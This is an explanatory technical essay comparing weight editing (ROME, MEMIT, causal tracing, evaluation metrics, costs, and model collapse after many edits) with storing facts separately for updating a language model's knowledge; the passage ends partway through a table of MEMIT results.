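# Updating what a language model knows: editing its weights or editing a separate knowledge store

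## Where a language model keeps facts, and what a good update must do

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until those probabilities fit a huge body of text. The model picks up facts during training, so it can continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Developers don't enter these facts one by one or get a list of them afterwards. Some of the facts also change after training ends.

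Suppose the board of an invented company, Calder Foods, replaces its chief executive, Ruth Amsel, with Peter Novak. A model trained last year still names Amsel. Retraining it from scratch would cost far too much for one fact, so researchers have developed knowledge editing, which changes what a trained model says about chosen facts without retraining it. Some researchers rewrite the weights. Others prefer to store such facts separately from the weights that do the reasoning, so that an owner can replace Amsel's name like an entry in a phone book. The question is whether separate storage makes updates safer and cheaper.

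### Facts in the weights

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors before it: at the word "Foods" in "the chief executive of Calder Foods", it can bring in "Calder" and "chief executive". The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. Both add their output to the running vector, so that layer *l* computes

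h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) comes from attention and m(l) from the feed-forward layer.

The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading them as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, such a layer computes

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

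Here K and V are matrices of weights, and f is a function that, in the model studied, turns negative numbers into zero. Each row kᵢ of K is a key, and each row vᵢ of V is its value. The layer compares the incoming vector with every key, then adds up the values, each scaled by how well its key matches. On this reading, a vector that encodes "chief executive of Calder Foods" matches keys whose values raise the probability of "Ruth".

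Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 65,536 keys. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Lower layers mostly responded to surface features such as the last word, while upper layers responded more to topics such as television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the word that followed the passage that most strongly activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, far above chance but still rare. A typical input also activated hundreds of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single memory in it. So even the original evidence for the idea doesn't support the view that each fact is stored in a single memory.

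People who edit weights mostly rely on a looser version of the idea, in which the whole second matrix stores associations between key vectors and value vectors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, give the example of a key that encodes "The capital of France is" and a value that encodes "Paris". In the simplest such memory the matrix is a sum, W = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ, and a lookup with key kᵢ returns

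W kᵢ = vᵢ(kᵢ·kᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(kⱼ·kᵢ)

The first term is the wanted fact, and the second is leakage from every other fact whose key overlaps with kᵢ. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) call these signal and cross-talk. They proved that a feed-forward layer with N parameters can store a number of facts proportional to N/log N, the best rate possible. Packing facts this densely may also explain why changing one so easily disturbs others. As a proof of concept, Garcia and colleagues replaced a transformer's entire feed-forward layer with one built to hold the new facts. This edited the facts almost perfectly, while earlier methods scored as low as about 30% when changing a tenth of the facts.

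It is less clear how cleanly facts separate from reasoning inside a real model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the weight components most tied to memorization. Fact recall got worse, while logical reasoning and the ability to answer from a supplied passage held up. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to move facts out of the weights, but arithmetic also got worse. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) read the earlier evidence as showing only partial specialisation between layers, and note that most tasks need both recall and reasoning.

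The two standard ways to change weights by further training are fine-tuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of new text. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less memory and compute. It freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two small matrices, which it trains. Weight editing is more targeted. The best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, calculate a change to a few feed-forward matrices so that Calder's key produces a new value.

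### Facts in a table or a document

The second place a fact can live is a conditional memory, a large table of learned vectors inside the model. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. At each position, the model takes the short token sequences that end there, fetches the vector stored for each, and feeds the result into the rest of its computation. At "Foods", for example, it would fetch one vector for "Calder Foods" and another for "of Calder Foods". The main example of a conditional memory is Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

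A person can't read these vectors any more than they can read ordinary weights, but the addresses are known, so an editor can work out exactly which entries the words "Calder Foods" will fetch and change only those. However, the addresses depend on wording. "Calder's new boss" fetches different entries, and the entries for "Calder Foods" are also fetched when somebody asks about the firm's headquarters.

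The third place is an external store, a database or document collection that the model reads when it answers. It might hold the line "Calder Foods, chief executive: Peter Novak", which anyone with access can read, date or delete. The usual way to connect a model to a store is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds text relevant to a question and places it in the model's input. An ordinary model that uses RAG still has Amsel in its weights. Researchers call a mismatch between the weights and the retrieved text a knowledge conflict. Limited memory language models are meant to avoid this by learning during training to look facts up.

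### How to tell whether an update worked

Efficacy, which some researchers call reliability, is how often an edited model gives the new answer to the prompts used for the edits, such as "The chief executive of Calder Foods is". Generalization is how often it gives the new answer to rewordings of those prompts, such as "Who runs Calder Foods?"

Locality, or specificity, is how well an edit preserves answers about unrelated facts, such as who runs Calder's main competitor. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, define it as the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model agrees with the original. By that definition, a wrong answer that stays wrong counts as a success, and an unedited model must score 100%. But in one of their experiments the unedited model scores 15.5, so the score there must measure something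 else, most likely agreement with reference answers. Locality figures from different experiments may therefore not be comparable. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, also warn that scoring against reference answers can miss shifts in the probabilities behind an answer, so they compare the model's output distribution before and after the edit.

A good update must also handle ripple effects, the other facts that must change because the edited fact changed. If Novak runs Calder Foods, the answer to "Where did the head of Calder Foods study?" changes as well. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this failure. After an edit, a model can name Rishi Sunak as prime minister and Akshata Murty as Sunak's wife, and still give Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's spouse. The question about the prime minister's spouse is a multi-hop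 question, one that a model can answer only by chaining two or more facts. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), research on editing traditionally measured only efficacy, generalization and locality. A method could do well on all three and still leave a model that relies on different chief executives of Calder Foods depending on how the question is asked.

The simpler scores also depend on how the model is tested. Many evaluations use teacher forcing, which means they feed the model the correct beginning of the answer and check only whether it predicts the next token. This can exaggerate success, so *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) lets the model write its own answer instead. When Ren and colleagues did the same, every method that modifies parameters scored well below the near-perfect results that earlier work had reported for single edits.

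Two further measures help detect damage that questions about single facts would not reveal. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a rise after an edit is a bad sign. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to mathematics, that researchers use as a rough check on general knowledge and ability.

### What "safer" and "cheaper" mean

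"Safer" covers five things that researchers can test separately:

- Does the update take effect? Efficacy, generalization and ripple effects all bear on this.
- Does it leave other abilities alone? Locality covers other facts; perplexity and MMLU cover broader damage.
- Can somebody check it? An auditor can open a document store and read Novak's name. With weights, the auditor has to question the model or study its internal activity, and then infer what it holds.
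- Can the owner undo it? The announcement might turn out to be a hoax. Deleting a record is easy, while taking one edit back out of weights that have since absorbed five hundred others may not be.
- Does it resist tampering? Anyone who can write to the store can plant a false chief executive, and anyone who can distribute an altered copy of the model can do it in the weights.

A readable store starts with a clear advantage over model weights for checking and undoing updates, but not for preventing tampering, because a store that its owner can easily change may be easy for others to change too.

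"Cheaper" has three parts. If a system costs B to build, u for each of U updates and q extra for each of Q queries, the total is

B + U·u + Q·q

Weight editing uses most of its computing time on preparation and on the edits themselves. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for its method on a single graphics card. Preparation took 17.7 minutes and each batch of 100 edits took 213 seconds, so 1,000 edits took 53 minutes including preparation, with no extra computation per query. AlphaEdit, an earlier weight editor, needed 10.8 hours of preparation on the same hardware.

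By contrast, Ren and colleagues found that adding plain text to a store was the fastest kind of update, but that retrieval and longer inputs slowed down every answer. No method they tested was fast at both updating and answering. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) explains that when a method keeps a separate item for each edit, memory grows in proportion to the number of edits. Search time also grows in proportion if the system scans every item, though an index can reduce this to roughly logarithmic growth.

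So which method takes less time overall depends on the number of queries. If retrieval added a twentieth of a second per query (an invented figure), those 53 minutes of editing would equal the delay on about 64,000 queries. A busy service would reach that number quickly, but a small firm's internal assistant might never reach it. This comparison leaves aside whether the two methods give equally good answers.

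### The two positions

Advocates of storing facts outside the weights want people to be able to read and replace a fact without changing anything else. For minor updates, He and colleagues advise against altering parameters at all. Their alternative, selective contextual reasoning, retrieves the stored text closest to the question and adds it to the prompt only if the model judges it relevant. Ren and colleagues applied a long sequence of updates to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and averaged reliability, generalization, locality and portability (their name for a group of tests that includes ripple effects). Selective contextual reasoning scored 60.2, while AlphaEdit, the best of the weight editors, scored 24.2.

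That gap is large, but the two papers share three authors, so the second is not an independent test of the first. The retrieval method also scored only 45.3 on portability, so giving a model the right fact doesn't guarantee that it will infer what follows from that fact. Ren and colleagues say their findings are not a wholesale rejection of weight editing.

Some advocates would go further and store less knowledge in the weights. *HRM-Text* (2026) proposes a compact reasoning core that gets its facts from curated documents, retrieval or learned memory modules, but the paper's model does not yet have retrieval or conditional memory.

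Researchers who edit weights reply that a separate store has its own problems. In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that retrieval depends on the quality of the search, uses up limited space in the model's input, and adds delay and complexity. They also object that knowledge piles up without anyone removing outdated entries. This last objection applies less to RAG, because they aim it at add-on memories such as SERAC, GRACE and WISE, which attach extra learned components to a model. The owner of a document store can delete the line about Amsel, but someone has to remember to do it.

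Liu, Liu and colleagues don't count retrieval as genuine parameter editing, and Markowitz and colleagues set it aside because it would "fundamentally alter the nature of the model". The distinction is partly a matter of terminology, which doesn't affect a customer who asks who runs Calder Foods. But it also has a practical consequence, because anyone who copies the model without its store and asks the same question will get the old chief executive's name.

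The best argument for weight edits is that they don't depend on retrieval. Yang and colleagues point out that a correction in the weights still works when retrieval misses the right document, ranks it too low or is switched off, and that it suits devices that run offline. It may also help when retrieval succeeds, because a model can still answer with an outdated fact from its weights even when its prompt contains the correct text. They conclude that the two approaches are complementary and suggest correcting the weights while keeping the store.

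## ROME and MEMIT: writing a new fact into the weights

Changing one fact in a model's weights requires knowing which weights to change and how to change them without disturbing everything else. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They traced where a model recalls a fact, then wrote a replacement there with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). MEMIT, from largely the same team, extends ROME to thousands of facts at once.

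ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In the invented example, the subject is Calder Foods, the relation is "chief executive", and the editor wants to replace the object, Ruth Amsel, with Peter Novak. Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, their method for finding where recall happens, runs the model three times on the same prompt.

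In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers record every internal vector, one for each token at each layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can then barely tell what the sentence is about and usually loses the answer, "Seattle". In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and let the computation continue from there. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that vector carried information that mattered. Two differences in probability summarize the result:

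total effect = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5% across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt helped, as expected, since the model computes its answer from the last one. The new finding was that restoring vectors also helped at an earlier site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. For Calder Foods, that site would be at the word "Foods".

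Meng and colleagues then compared the feed-forward and attention parts of each layer. Restoring the output of one feed-forward layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten consecutive ones and attributed the effect to the middle of that range. At the subject's last token, this recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they froze the feed-forward layers at that token in their corrupted state, restoring early vectors no longer helped. Freezing attention did not have this effect. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers take in a vector that encodes the subject and add what the model associates with it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

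These are averages, and some facts are exceptions. For example, when GPT-2 XL predicts where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered, the decisive word is "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

They chose to edit layer 18, near the centre of the feed-forward effect, though they conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well.

### Finding the key and the value

ROME changes only W, the second matrix of the chosen feed-forward layer. It treats W as the kind of memory described earlier, which turns a key vector into a value vector. The edit needs a key k∗ that stands for Calder Foods and a value v∗ that makes the model answer "Peter Novak".

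To get the key, the editor feeds the model text that ends in the subject's name and reads the vector that enters W at the last token. That vector depends somewhat on the preceding words, so ROME averages it over N short random openings xⱼ, which the model itself generates:

k∗ = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here, s is the subject. The implementation uses 20 openings, half five tokens long and half ten. Without them, ROME's overall score on the main benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

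To get the value, the editor leaves the weights alone and treats the layer's output at "Foods" as a free vector z. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that also trains models, adjusts z to make this quantity small:

(1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z(o∗ | xⱼ + p) + KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

P_z is the model's output distribution when z replaces the layer's real output, p is the prompt "The chief executive of Calder Foods is", and o∗ is "Peter Novak". The logarithm term shrinks as the new answer becomes more likely. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) compares the model's output distributions before and after the replacement on p′, the prompt "Calder Foods is a". This helps keep the model describing Calder Foods as the same kind of thing. The z reached after at most 20 steps is v∗.

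The key contains the subject but not the relation. A question about Calder's headquarters produces much the same key, so the new value enters that computation too. Only the KL term limits side effects there, and it doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift.

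An edit also works in only one direction. Teaching the model that Calder's chief executive is Novak doesn't teach it that Novak runs Calder; that requires a separate edit.

### The rank-one update

The last step is to change W so that it maps k∗ to v∗ and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values, and write C = KKᵀ. Assume that training made W the best least-squares fit to those pairs, which means that WC = VKᵀ. The new matrix Ŵ should solve

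minimize ½‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗

The standard tool for a problem with a constraint is a Lagrangian, which attaches a vector of multipliers Λ to the condition:

L(Ŵ, Λ) = ½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk∗ − v∗)

Setting its derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting WC = VKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ. If C has an inverse, then, because C is symmetric,

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

Putting this back into Ŵk∗ = v∗ gives the multipliers:

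Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The numerator is the difference between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives ROME its name. Nobody has a list of the keys a model stored in training, so the editor estimates C from the keys the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text.

An example with two-number keys shows what the formula does. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key maps to itself, and suppose the editor wants the key (1, 1) to return (3, 0). Before the edit it returns (1, 1), so the gap between the desired and current outputs is (2, −1). The denominator k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ is 2, which makes Λ = (1, −0.5). Adding Λ times the row (1, 1) to the identity gives a matrix Ŵ with rows (2, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5).

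This Ŵ sends (1, 1) to (3, 0), as intended. It leaves (1, −1) where it was, because that key is perpendicular to (1, 1). But the key (1, 0), which nobody asked to change, now returns (2, −0.5). It has moved by (1, −0.5), half the gap. For any key k, the shift is

Ŵk − Wk = (v∗ − Wk∗) · (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The last factor is 1 for k∗ itself, 0 for a key with no overlap and ½ for (1, 0). So interference grows with the overlap between keys. If a rival food company's key resembles Calder's, the layer's output for that company will also include part of the change that encodes Calder's new chief executive.

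C determines which keys the formula protects. Suppose the memory already holds four copies of the key (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The same edit then moves the output for (1, 0) by a fifth of the gap and the output for (0, 1) by four fifths. ROME therefore shifts the damage from directions that are common in ordinary text to rarer ones.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

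ROME writes one fact per update, and repeating it soon goes wrong. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it held up for about ten edits in a row and was deteriorating by 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore designed MEMIT to insert a whole batch in one calculation. They replaced the exact constraint with a further squared error:

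W₁ = argmin over Ŵ of Σ_old ‖Ŵkᵢ − mᵢ‖² + Σ_new ‖Ŵkᵢ − mᵢ‖²

Here mᵢ is the value that belongs with key kᵢ. If K₁ holds the new keys, M₁ their values, and R = M₁ − W₀K₁ the gaps under the original matrix W₀, the same kind of algebra as before gives the change to W₀:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ again estimates how the old keys are distributed, but here it is multiplied by a number λ that sets how much weight old associations get relative to new ones. Raising λ improves locality but lowers efficacy and generalization. The team chose λ = 15,000 for GPT-J.

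*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT both balance preserving old outputs against memorizing new ones, and differ only in how closely the edit must match the new output. ROME requires an exact match, while MEMIT aims for a close one. In the two-number example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would send (1, 1) to (7/3, 1/3), two thirds of the way to (3, 0). In return, (1, 0) would move by a third of the gap, instead of half as with ROME.

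An edit that stops short in one layer needs help from others. Liu and colleagues, the same researchers who object to relying on retrieval, give this as the reason for spreading edits over several layers. In GPT-J, MEMIT uses layers 3 to 8. The editor first finds, by gradient descent, a vector z that would produce the new answer if it replaced the running vector at the subject's last token after layer 8. Then the editor works upwards from layer 3, and asks each layer l to supply a share of what is still missing:

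r(l) = (z − h(L)) / (L − l + 1), with L = 8

The edit to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap. It changes the input of every later layer, so the editor runs the model again before editing layer 4, where the target is a fifth of the remainder. The edit to layer 8 is meant to close whatever is left.

The scheme assumes that a push at layer 3 or 4 still points in the right direction when it reaches the last edited layer. Liu and colleagues tested this with 2,000 MEMIT edits to layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured the cosine similarity between each push and its effect at layer 8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It was 0.72 for pushes from layer 7, 0.54 from layer 6 and 0.34 from layer 4. These positive values mean the early edits help, but much of their effect is in other directions, and adding still earlier layers would probably help little.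 They instead propose finding the target at the first edited layer and taking the targets for the rest from the model's own forward computation.

### The original results

Both teams tested mainly on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that Meng, Bau and colleagues built for testing edits. Each record gives a false fact to insert, for example that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, so that the model can't have learned it already. An edit counts as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. Generalization is measured by the same test on reworded prompts. Locality is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the true answer remains more probable than the new one. These tests are lenient, since a model can pass them without ever generating the new answer.

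| Model | Method and number of edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Locality before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME, single edits | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| GPT-J | ROME, single edits | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | ROME, 10,000 in a row | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT, batch of 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | MEMIT, batch of 10,000 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 81.6 |

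The single-edit figures were impressive in 2022 because the edits were local. Plain fine-tuning of one GPT-J layer also reached 100% efficacy, but the fine-tuned model gave the wrong answer on nearly 90% of the prompts about similar subjects. ROME's edits also carried over into free text. After an edit that changed Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited Curie with the first vaccine, while its account of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's text with text from a constrained form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, though they found it somewhat less fluent.

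After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, the model favored the new answer over the old one only about half the time. MEMIT kept most of its efficacy at that scale and lost about ten points of locality. Fine-tuning on the same 10,000 facts scored 99.4 for efficacy, but the model could no longer write coherent text, so efficacy alone is a poor measure of whether an edit worked.

A model's owner is more likely to want to insert true facts. Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on 10,000 of them from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, using a stricter test in which the right answer had to be the model's top prediction. MEMIT scored 96.7 for efficacy and 89.7 for generalization, while accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6. They also wrote the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J within a week of the vote, with 100% efficacy and 94% generalization. Next, they wrote in the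 constellations of 289 stars, which raised GPT-J's accuracy on them from 53% to 86%.

These results are old and come from models far smaller than current ones. The 10,000 facts also arrived in a single batch, whereas in practice a model's owner gets new facts over months. Long sequences of edits can make a model collapse, a problem that AlphaEdit tries to solve. The evaluations also left out multi-hop questions, which edited models often get wrong.

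### What an edit costs

Weight edits add no computation to a query, so the total depends only on the preparation and the edits themselves. Each edit takes seconds (u in the earlier formula). On one Nvidia A6000 graphics card, ROME took about 2 seconds per edit for GPT-2 XL. For GPT-J it took about 4 seconds, or 12.3 hours for 10,000 edits. MEMIT made the same 10,000 edits in 7.4 hours. Finding the target vectors one at a time took 6.5 of those hours, but that work could run in parallel. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports similar times for MEMIT, about 9 hours for GPT-J and 3.6 hours for a LLaMA model at lower numerical precision.

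Preparation, B, can take much longer. Before the first edit to each new model, someone has to estimate C by running text through that model. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, report that this usually takes 44 million tokens per edited layer. That took 36 hours for GPT-J on a single A6000, nearly five times as long as making 10,000 edits, and about 40 hours for Llama-2-7B.

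This takes less time on more recent hardware. In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) estimate 25 hours for Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia H200, or 56 hours on the older A100. Those totals cover all 32 layers, but MEMIT edits only five. Interpolating between the paper's times for individual layers gives a little over two hours for those five layers on the H200 and about five hours on the A100.

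Even that preparation may be mostly unnecessary. The formula only needs an invertible matrix, which requires at least as many independent keys in the sample as a key has entries (16,384 in GPT-J). Gupta and colleagues found that twice that number, less than 0.1% of the usual sample, gave GPT-J nearly the same editing scores as the full 44 million. Llama-2-7B needed about ten times the minimum, or 0.25% of the usual sample. With these smaller samples, preparation takes minutes. They tested single edits and batches of up to 1,024, but not long sequences of edits, and they didn't check whether the smaller sample does more harm to the model's other abilities.

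The time per edit also depends on the length of the new text. Eskandar and colleagues replaced 600 false sentences in biographies with the correct ones from Wikipedia, so each edit inserted a full sentence, whereas a CounterFact edit inserts a name. Their figures imply that MEMIT took about 24 seconds per edit on an H200, including preparation for five layers spread over the 600 edits. Their own method, LOKI, took 17.6 seconds and needs no preparation, because it uses the weights themselves to work out which directions are safe to change.

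### Does a fact have a location?

Causal tracing pointed to the middle feed-forward layers as the place where facts are stored, and ROME's success in editing those layers seemed to confirm it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each with ROME at nine different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best where the tracing effect is strongest.

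Tracing effects did not predict edit success. At most layers the correlation between the two was close to zero, and at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Many of the facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but edits within that range still changed them.

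Tracing explained little of the variation in editing success, even when the choice of layer left much of it unexplained. ROME alone was a weak test of this, because it scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation presumably comes from its failure there. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and set other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on an artificial task that copied the conditions of causal tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject.

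Hase and colleagues' explanation is that all layers add to the same running vector, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what five or ten others have contributed. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar, but the two teams disagree about how surprising it is. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that swapping a transformer's layers has little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that it does great damage, in which case it should matter where a fact enters.

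Tracing can still indicate a promising region to edit on average, although it can't pick the best layer for a particular fact. ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens, as the tracing results suggested. MEMIT also did considerably worse when it edited late layers with weak tracing effects.

Trial and error can beat causal tracing even at finding the layer that works best on average. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited three models at every layer, using a corrected version of ROME. In most of their tests, one fixed layer per model and dataset did almost as well as the best layer for each separate fact. On a set of biographies, the best fixed layer in Gemma3-12B scored 0.85 for efficacy, against 0.93 for the best layer fact by fact and 0.68 for the layer that causal tracing picked. LOKI instead chooses layers afresh for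 each fact, because its designers believe that fixed layers limit editing. It beat earlier methods, but it also changes how the edit protects old knowledge, so its overall lead doesn't show whether choosing layers this way helps. Datta and colleagues' results suggest that there is usually little to gain from choosing layers fact by fact, at least for single edits.

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses it to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B. But the results can change with details that shouldn't affect where a fact is stored. *Moir* (2026) reports that in a Qwen3 model the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL and got layer 16, 12 or 20 depending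 on how they worded the sentence. These are single cases, not a systematic sample. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one, tracing matched the best layers for editing almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). In the other, the match was weak (0.33) because edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified.

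It seems safest, then, to treat where a model carries a fact while it answers and where an editor can change the answer as separate questions. Hase and colleagues draw the same distinction and warn that a successful edit is no evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to remove the old fact. Benz and colleagues used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany in GPT-2 XL, then looked at which words each layer favoured. In the original model, "South Africa" first appeared among the leading candidates at layer 39. In the edited model, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had replaced one stored country with another, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. The edit may instead have added a signal strong enough to override the original. An owner who edits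 the fact about Calder Foods this way can't assume that the edit has removed Amsel's name from the weights.

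## What happens to a model after thousands of weight edits

An owner who relies on weight edits will keep making them for years. Each edit slightly shifts the model's output for other keys that overlap with the edited one, and these shifts can add up over hundreds of edits. But the original version of ROME could ruin a model with a single edit.

### One edit that ruins a model

Benz and colleagues used ROME to teach GPT-2 XL that Sri Lanka lies south of Australia and that Paris is the capital of Germany. Neither edit did measurable harm elsewhere. They then taught the model that China is in Antarctica, and its perplexity rose about fiftyfold.

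The trouble comes from the number that ROME divides by, k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗, which is always positive if both k∗ are the same vector. But *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that the released code mixed k̄, the key averaged over random openings that the derivation calls for, with kᵤ, the key from the bare prompt. The code therefore divided by k̄ᵀC⁻¹kᵤ, which can be close to zero.

The earlier two-number example shows how bad this can get. Let W and C be the identity again, and suppose that k̄ is (1, 1) but kᵤ is (1, −0.98). The denominator is then 0.02 instead of 2. To send kᵤ to (3, 0), ROME needs Λ = (100, 49). The edit works, but it also moves the output for the bystander key (1, 0) by (100, 49) and overwhelms nearly everything else the layer computes.

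Whether the two keys differ this much depends on where the subject appears in the prompt. According to *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), nearly all the disastrous edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its key differs quite a lot from those of later tokens. "China" met both conditions, but "Sri Lanka" is more than one token long, and "Germany" came in the middle of its sentence. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral avoid the problem because their tokenizers put a special token at the start of every input.

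A version of ROME called R-ROME fixes this by using the averaged key throughout. Benz and colleagues found that the China edit gave normal values again with R-ROME. But R-ROME doesn't prevent the slower damage from many edits. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) used it to make 743 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one at a time. Afterwards the model gave the new answer to only 0.4% of the edit prompts.

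### Why results for MEMIT disagree

MEMIT should work better over long sequences of edits, since it spreads each change across several layers and can edit many facts in one calculation. Some results support this. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026), ROME had lost all its edits and all the unrelated answers after 25 edits in a row to GPT-2 XL. It also collapsed on GPT-J, while MEMIT, in the same test on that model, kept all its edits and all the unrelated answers at every recorded checkpoint.

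Other results look like the opposite. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used MEMIT to insert medical facts into two Llama models. By 50 edits, both models scored zero on trivia questions and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and their output was nonsense such as random punctuation. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) made 1,000 MEMIT edits to each of two models. The Qwen model's performance fell slightly, while the Mistral model fell to chance on MMLU (0.25). *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also reports opposite results for two models.

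| Study | Model | MEMIT edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-J | 2,000, in batches of 100 | efficacy 98.6% |
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 2,000, in batches of 100 | efficacy 65.7% |
| Anand | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000, in batches of 100 | MMLU from 0.6275 to 0.6050 |
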